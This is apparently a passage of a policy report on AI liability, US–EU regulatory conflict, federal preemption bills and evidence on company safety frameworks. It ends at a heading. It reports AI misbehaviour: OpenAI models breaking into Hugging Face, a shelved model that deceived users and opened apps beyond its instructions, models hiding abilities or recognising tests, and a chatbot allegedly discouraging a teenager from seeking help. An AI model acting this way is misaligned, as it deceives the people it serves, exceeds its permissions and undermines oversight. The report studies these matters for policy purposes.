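If a diabetes app that runs on another company's model recommends ten times the right dose of insulin, the patient can sue the app's maker, and possibly the model's developer too if the model was a defective component. The app's maker can also be liable for defects in later updates under its control.

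The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, so a worker wrongly rejected by the hiring tool from Lyon would have to sue under another law. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its losses after an AI system attacked its network. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer doesn't supply it commercially.

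A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may matter a great deal for frontier models, which often have abilities that their developers discover only after release. But a developer that skipped a well-known test would have difficulty using that defence.

### Lawsuits over American chatbots

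American victims can sue for negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. They can also sue under product liability law, which in many states lets them argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate. State law governs both kinds of claim, so the details vary.

The best-known early case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused his death.

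In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying he had misused the product and got around its safeguards. The case raises the question of how much responsibility a company should bear when a person's own act comes between the chatbot's answer and the death.

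The lawsuits seem to have changed how the companies behave, though legislators and the FTC were also putting pressure on them. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025.

The frontier AI laws may help future claimants too. A claimant could use a developer's published risk assessment to argue that the developer knew about a danger, or its safety framework to argue that the developer fell below its own standard of care. This could give developers' lawyers another reason to keep such documents vague.

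### Harm too large to pay for

Liability deters a company best when the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. If a chatbot contributes to 50 deaths and each family wins $10 million, the developer owes $500 million. A large developer can afford that, so it has a reason to spend money on preventing the deaths. The families can also use the conversations as evidence in court.

A catastrophe would be different. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage:

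| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 0.001 × $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected cost to the company | 0.001 × $500 billion | $500 million |

The company can't lose more than it is worth. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend more than $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, though that safeguard would be worth $10 billion to everyone else. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Limited liability adds to it, because shareholders can lose only what they invested.

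Proof would also be harder. Investigators might never find out which model helped the attackers, or whether they could have managed without one. A model that had escaped its developer's control might leave no reliable records.

Nuclear power had a similar problem, and American law dealt with it partly through compulsory insurance. Reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. In return, the law caps the operators' liability. Insurers could demand safety measures from AI developers and charge careless ones more, but they have little data for calculating the risk. Every reactor also needs a licence, so nuclear insurance supplements regulation rather than replacing it.

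The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If a model caused limited harm but could easily have caused a disaster, a court could add punitive damages that reflected the disaster. The main obstacle in the United States is that the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. For an accident that did $2 million of damage, punitive damages would usually be less than $20 million, even if the accident nearly killed thousands of people.

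## Who decides, and how easily the rules can be undone

In the EU, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and member states have little room to write competing rules. American states can write their own rules until Congress or a court stops them. Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried several ways to stop them, but by early December 2026 they had not displaced any of the three state laws on frontier models.

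### The division of powers in the EU

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, so the Lyon company with its hiring tool would answer mainly to French authorities and a competitor in Milan to Italian ones. The AI Board advises the Commission and tries to keep national enforcement consistent, but it can't overrule the Commission's AI Office.

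Under the Act's first recital, a member state may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. National governments may still give workers more protection than the Act does and set stricter limits on police use of live facial recognition. They also keep control of military AI and national security.

Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, but it mostly makes limited additions to the AI Act, such as naming the Italian supervisory authorities and criminalizing the spread of harmful deepfakes.

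France could not pass its own version of SB 53. Developers therefore avoid 27 national sets of duties, but member states can't step in if the Commission enforces the rules slowly or badly. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but it can't use them itself.

### How an American state law can fall

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law if Congress expressly displaces the state law or if the two conflict. Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech.

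In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California AI law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes, because a 1996 federal statute protects platforms from such duties.

Congress has not overridden state AI laws in general, though Republicans have tried. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate first weakened this moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort there, voted for removal only after a compromise with another Republican had collapsed. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

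### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. California had a lot at stake, since it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
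- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. It also had to withhold part of a $42 billion broadband programme from states that had such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state rules.
- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

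None of this repeals a state law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and a president's order binds federal officials, not California's legislature. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, a state law loses its force only after the Commerce Department refers it to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Until then, developers have to obey the state law.

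The attorney general's memorandum creating the task force lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for these lawsuits. That would be difficult to prove against SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farmers were in other states, and it rejected the idea that large effects outside a state are enough to invalidate its law.

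Opponents could also argue that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal regulations, but hardly any federal regulations cover frontier models. A free speech claim may have a better chance, because the state laws force companies to publish documents, though courts often let governments require factual disclosures.

The threat to withhold broadband money also has a legal weakness, because Congress created the programme and an agency can't freely add conditions that Congress didn't set.

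### The lawsuits so far

The main cases began with xAI, and the Justice Department joined or supported the company in two of them.

xAI argued that Colorado's original law on AI discrimination compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department relied on equal protection, claiming that the law would itself make companies discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado's law was the only state AI law that Trump's order had mentioned by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

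No court had ruled on these arguments when Colorado replaced the law in May 2026. The lawsuit may have encouraged the legislature to act, but technology companies had already been pressing for changes, so the suit's effect is hard to judge. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July the administration cited the repealed law in a new proposal against state AI rules. The lawsuit was still open in October, when *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended.

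xAI has also challenged AB 2013, a Californian law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. California has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal because the law serves an important interest in transparency, Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. This case matters more for long-term safety than the others, since SB 53 also depends on compulsory publication.

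In August the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused to block it mainly because of xAI's delay, so the ruling settles little about what states may regulate.

### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework proposing what the order could not achieve. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models or to punish a developer for crimes that other people committed with its model. They would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, so the states would get little in return for the lost powers.

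Members of Congress have since proposed to displace state laws in exchange for federal duties. These are the main proposals on catastrophic risk:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Outside audits | Power to stop a model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Displaces laws on developing models for three years | Compulsory | None reported | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
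| FRONTIER Act, July | Permanently displaces rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Compulsory for large developers, with continuous checks on the very largest | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | None reported | None reported | Homeland Security can order emergency action | Introduced in the House, not passed |
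| Senate draft, reported in September | Overrides state AI laws | Senators disagree about who should test | Government could block a release | No text published when reported |

An older bill with a similar aim, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to an evaluation programme at the Energy Department before release.

#### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

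Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released their draft two days after Trump's June order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, but not laws on their use. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists compulsory third-party audits and whistleblower protections among the draft's other provisions.

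Opposition to the draft did not simply follow party lines. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it displaced more protection than it offered. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

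#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill has three sponsors from each party, and that four of the six sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees responsible for it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on matters such as the workforce.

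*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, uses the same compute threshold as SB 53 but places developers in tiers by spending as well as revenue. It defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million in the same period. This would cover more firms than California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, though a company with no product on sale would still avoid the heavier duties.

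The bill would also close the gap in SB 53's incident reporting by requiring developers to report any theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the July break-ins.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced its risks to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

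No enacted American law has such a standard. It would be very hard to apply, because someone would have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic. Enormous expected benefits could also justify a large risk. But a verifier could at least challenge the developer's estimate.

The duty would begin a year after the department first licensed a verifier able to take on the work. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This immunity might attract more firms, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

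#### How an emergency order would work

The bill's most important addition is a power to stop a model:

1. The Secretary of Commerce decides provisionally that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
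3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts for 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

An order could cover development and internal use as well as sales, so the Secretary could act against a model still in testing. The AI Office's authority to do this is disputed. A company that disobeyed the Secretary's order could owe $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to ten years.

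Courts could hear constitutional claims at any time, but could not otherwise review a provisional order until the final order was issued. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales because of a mistaken order.

The word "imminent" would restrain the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and its definition of catastrophic risk, nearly the same as SB 53's, sets no time limit for the harm. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary suspend a model that presents such a risk today, even if nobody expects an attack for years. Early action could be valuable, but the wording could also help an official punish a company for political reasons.

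However, the bill would make this procedure the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they arguably did in June, but could still use them to keep a model from foreign rivals.

#### Which state laws would survive

States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the targets. The wording could still lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that SB 53's duties are older than the federal law and so are not "new".

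SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside those subjects and would probably survive. The bill's wording would even allow a state to pass a ban like SB 1047's on releasing dangerous models, though a court might find that it conflicted with the federal system. States could also keep regulating AI in hiring, protecting children and deciding which AI systems their agencies buy.

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI, praised the "narrower preemption". It is much narrower than the preemption in the June draft, but it has no end date, while the June version would have lapsed after three years. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements were weak, states could not add their own, although their attorneys general could sue developers for breaking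 the federal law.

#### The other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Congress would have to choose between this power and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because the FRONTIER Act would exclude other federal procedures for the same purpose.

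Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill in September with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. The bill would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

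This would be the closest American equivalent to SB 1047, but with a federal veto over releases. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety.

Work on federal rules continued after the November elections. Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that month, and the outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, also appeared.

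### What the midterm elections change

Members can reintroduce the bills that lapse in January 2027, but Democrats will then chair the committees and decide which ones reach a vote. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has been at the centre of the negotiations.

A bill that displaced state laws and offered little in return would now be unlikely to pass. A strict federal law that left state laws in place would also struggle, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it until his term ends in January 2029. The most likely route to a federal law is therefore still a bargain in which Republicans get a single national rule and Democrats get enforceable duties.

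Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the elections could also bring tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Tougher oversight does not need Trump's consent, because Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and call witnesses. They could ask why CAISI stopped publishing its reports or how the government chooses its trusted partners.

### One national rule or many experiments?

The administration's main argument for a national rule is that companies can't cope with what the Justice Department's memorandum calls "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", and that start-ups suffer most. This is a fair criticism of laws on particular uses of AI, since a small firm that sells hiring software in 20 states may need lawyers in all of them. It is much less convincing for the frontier laws, whose main duties fall only on very large companies and are nearly the same in all three states.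 The FRONTIER Act would therefore remove the state laws that do the least harm to small firms.

There is a better argument for national rules on catastrophic risk. An epidemic would cross state borders. The federal government has weapons scientists, classified intelligence and diplomats, while California's reports go to an office that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes. A single state's law can also shape an AI model used across the country, so people in Ohio may live under rules they had no vote on.

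The case for letting states regulate AI begins with Congress's record. California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, and Illinois added compulsory audits ten months later. Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk in that time. A national ban on state laws would have prevented both state measures without replacing them.

States can also correct a mistake before it affects the whole country, as Colorado did when it replaced its law. Other states can copy what works. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. If these disclosures prove useful, other states can require the same.

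This kind of learning works less well for catastrophes, because states can't compare outcomes until a catastrophe happens. They can still compare how detailed the safety frameworks are, how many incidents companies report, and whether auditors find problems.

Congress could combine most of these advantages by setting a minimum and letting states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. Developers would object that the strictest state would then set the rules for everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a compromise in which federal law would preempt state law only narrowly, and only if it provided real protection. The group thinks the government should at first check developers' safety itself, because there is no mature private market for this work, and should always keep the power to act. This compromise seems better than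 the FRONTIER Act's approach, because states would lose their powers only once the federal system could replace them.

### American pressure on the EU

American companies make most of the models with systemic risk, so the AI Act is also a trade issue. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the code in July anyway, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August.

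In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the EU should change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus five days earlier. This timing doesn't show that Washington caused the delay in the high-risk rules, since European companies had also asked for a pause and the technical standards were late. The Omnibus also did not change the starting date of the rules for general-purpose models, although those rules matter most to American developers.

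Pressure may have more effect on enforcement. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU and also decides whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic. If a fine might lead to new tariffs on German cars, some commissioners will be tempted to wait. No national regulator could act in the Commission's place.

### How long the rules last

| Rule | Who can undo it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
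| US executive order | The president | Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day |
| US federal statute | Both chambers and the president, or a court | No general AI statute exists |
| US state statute | The state's lawmakers, Congress or a court | Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect |
| EU regulation | Parliament and Council on a proposal from the Commission, or the Court of Justice | The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties |

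Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump's orders of December 2025 and June 2026 could end just as quickly. This makes it risky for a company to invest heavily in complying with an order, particularly a voluntary one.

A federal statute would last much longer, because the obstacles that make it hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. That is an advantage if the law is good, but if Congress wrote a compute threshold or a weak safety standard into a statute, it might take years to agree on a correction. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by letting the Commerce Department raise the thresholds. The sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them, which the department would need as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

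An EU regulation is also difficult to change. Only the Commission can formally propose an amendment, which must then be approved by the Parliament and by at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Even so, the AI Omnibus took only about eight months from proposal to law, because most governments wanted the delay and the old deadline was close. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new regulation, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

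A law can also lose much of its effect without anyone repealing it. A new attorney general in California could decide not to bring cases under SB 53, and the Commission could keep sending questions to developers without ever opening an investigation. Outsiders would find that harder to notice than a repeal, since regulators don't have to announce cases they choose not to bring.

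## Evidence on what the rules have changed

Researchers have measured changes in AI companies' published safety policies, but they know much less about whether the companies' behavior has changed. The rules are also new. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four.

### Promises from before the laws

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they began making in 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

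The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since it had good reasons not to describe its defences and had not promised to publish them. Some of the companies also build few models of their own. The scores can't show what the commitments changed, because a company might have done the same things anyway.

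*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers shortly before SB 53 took effect, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

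These scores measure distance from a demanding ideal, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke the law. A more useful benchmark is the 54% that an imaginary company would score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore have tripled the median score by adopting practices already in use.

A 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers, which CSIS cites, seems to point the other way. It found a great deal of agreement between companies' frameworks and the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice. Both findings can be right, because a company's framework may cover every topic in the code and still contain only weak commitments on each, for instance that the company "may consider" a pause.

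### Frameworks since the laws took effect

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests that the laws made companies write more, but their models were also becoming more dangerous, which is another reason to do so.

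*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how frameworks change. Zhu collected every public version of the 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of those developers. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

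The company had published an account of the changes in eight of the revisions. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, and a reader could not fully identify 64% of them from the accounts. For about half of these, the account at least mentioned the kind of commitment involved. For the rest, which made up 30% of all 392 changes, it gave no indication of the change.

Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of meeting it. A later version referred only to "historical rates", although DeepMind said in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

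Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Companies were also less open about these changes. Readers couldn't fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, just under half of all the changes were weakenings, but a simple count doesn't show whether the new commitments matter more than the lost ones.

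Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect:

| | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a published account | 3 | 5 |
| Changes a reader could not fully identify | 60% | 67% |
| Existing commitments changed for the weaker, as a share of those changed | 78% | 72% |

With so few revisions, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they show no sign that California's duty to justify material changes has made revisions easier to follow. The findings also call for caution because no second person has independently confirmed Zhu's judgments; AI models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks.

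Zhu's data include one possible breach of SB 53, which requires a published justification for material changes. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. California's attorney general would have good reason to ask xAI about this. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, and the law might define a material change more broadly than Zhu does.

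The clearest sign that SB 53 has changed a document is the compliance framework that Anthropic now has, separate from its voluntary policy. In it, the company promises to justify material updates within 30 days, in almost the same words as the law. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but outsiders cannot check it against the first three because Anthropic has withdrawn them.

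Zhu proposes that the law should make developers list every material change to a framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little effort, since the people revising a framework must already know what they are changing. It would also help Illinois's auditors, who might otherwise check a company against a promise it had quietly weakened.

Even a perfect list of promises would not show whether they were kept. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

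There is less evidence on smaller developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined descriptions of models and other material on Hugging Face up to 3 September 2026. Of the 1,394 that mentioned the AI Act, 1,128 did so in short statements on compliance and responsibility, in which publishers mostly said who was responsible, not how they complied. Many of these publishers may have no duties under the Act, and others may comply without mentioning it, so these figures do not show how many publishers violate it.

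### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal material can learn more about its conduct than a reader of its website. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The three reviewers work for METR, which also investigated OpenAI's break-in.

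Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

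Reassurance based on the models' limited abilities will stop being valid as the models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

The reviewers couldn't check the underlying facts because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and some details of method after hearing the company's comments.

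METR had much better access for a second review, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report.

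The public can see little of the evidence behind that judgment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the second review, METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the material could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible for safety as well as business, but the removals leave readers with little means of testing METR's conclusion.

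Outside review can still improve a company's work. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

No American law in force required Anthropic to give METR access. Even under Illinois's audit rules, a company could pass an audit by following its own framework while having only a weak argument that its models are safe.

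### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The company gave up a model that, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it had expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

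This decision was a change in conduct, which a longer framework is not. But neither article mentions a law, and OpenAI said it was applying its own standard.

SB 53 could have played a part, since it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The reports don't show whether OpenAI's "bar" came from its published framework or was only an internal standard. If the framework ruled out releasing a model like this one, a release would have been illegal in California. If the bar was only internal, OpenAI could have lowered it without breaking that law.

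The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, may also have mattered, and the AI Office had begun sending developers formal questions about safety a month earlier. But neither the Commission nor California had ordered OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, it was preparing to sell shares, and it signed the White House accord the day after the announcement. An assistant that deceives its users and opens their apps without permission is also a bad product. Legal pressure may have contributed, but the company would quite possibly have made the same decision without it.

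In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers waited only weeks for an upgrade. That month, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

In a similar case, Anthropic decided in April to give Mythos only to selected organisations, which was consistent with the promise it had made at Seoul. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this decision, and that a company with different priorities might have released the model more widely.

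### Have EU rules spread abroad?

The "Brussels effect" is Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules to other parts of the world. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in two ways.

In the first, companies follow EU rules elsewhere because it is cheaper than making two versions of a product. This is more likely if:

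- the EU market is too large to abandon;
- the EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules;
- the EU has the expertise to write and enforce them well;
- customers keep buying even if the rules make the product dearer or slightly worse;
- a separate version for other markets would be expensive.

The last condition matters a great deal for frontier models. If a developer removed dangerous biology from its training data to satisfy the AI Office, it would have little reason to train a second model for Americans that included it. A notice telling people they are talking to a machine is different, because the developer can easily show it only in Europe.

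The second way is for other governments to pass similar laws. They may do this because they think the EU's rules are good, encounter them in international negotiations, or want better access to European trade. If their companies already follow EU rules, a similar law at home costs those companies little.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the first kind of spread mainly for high-risk products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the duties that apply to those products. They also thought that China was more likely than the United States to copy EU law.

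The American state laws resemble the EU's rules for frontier models, but CSIS doubts that this is a Brussels effect and calls it "coevolution". Biden's executive order came before the political agreement on the AI Act, and the order's compute threshold became a reference point for the EU's negotiators and for most of the state bills. Like Bengio, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the EU and the American efforts. He was a vice-chair of the EU group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

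Another explanation is that both sides copied the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, before either the AI Act or SB 53 was final. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The finding is reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules.

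This explains the frameworks better than a Brussels effect does. It doesn't explain the rest of the laws, since companies had not volunteered to pay penalties or to report incidents to regulators by a deadline. The industry also resisted mandatory outside evaluation in Europe and in several American states. Legislators seem to have adopted the companies' central idea and added duties the companies had left out.

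A duty found in the EU's code but not in the state laws, such as assessing harmful manipulation, is a better test of European influence. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. That September, two months after the Commission published the code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, which isn't limited to Europe. This is the sort of change European influence would produce, but DeepMind had studied manipulation for years, so the timing doesn't prove that the code caused it. OpenAI signed the same code, but its 2025 framework doesn't show whether it now assesses manipulation for the AI Office.

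There is a similar case in privacy law. In April 2023, three days before ChatGPT became available again in Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training.

European experts are also trying to influence American federal policy. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reported their advice to base tests on specific threats, such as a biological attack, and to have several independent groups verify the results. Since the White House hasn't published its framework, outsiders can't tell whether it took the advice.

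### Has regulation cost Europe innovation?

#### Compliance costs

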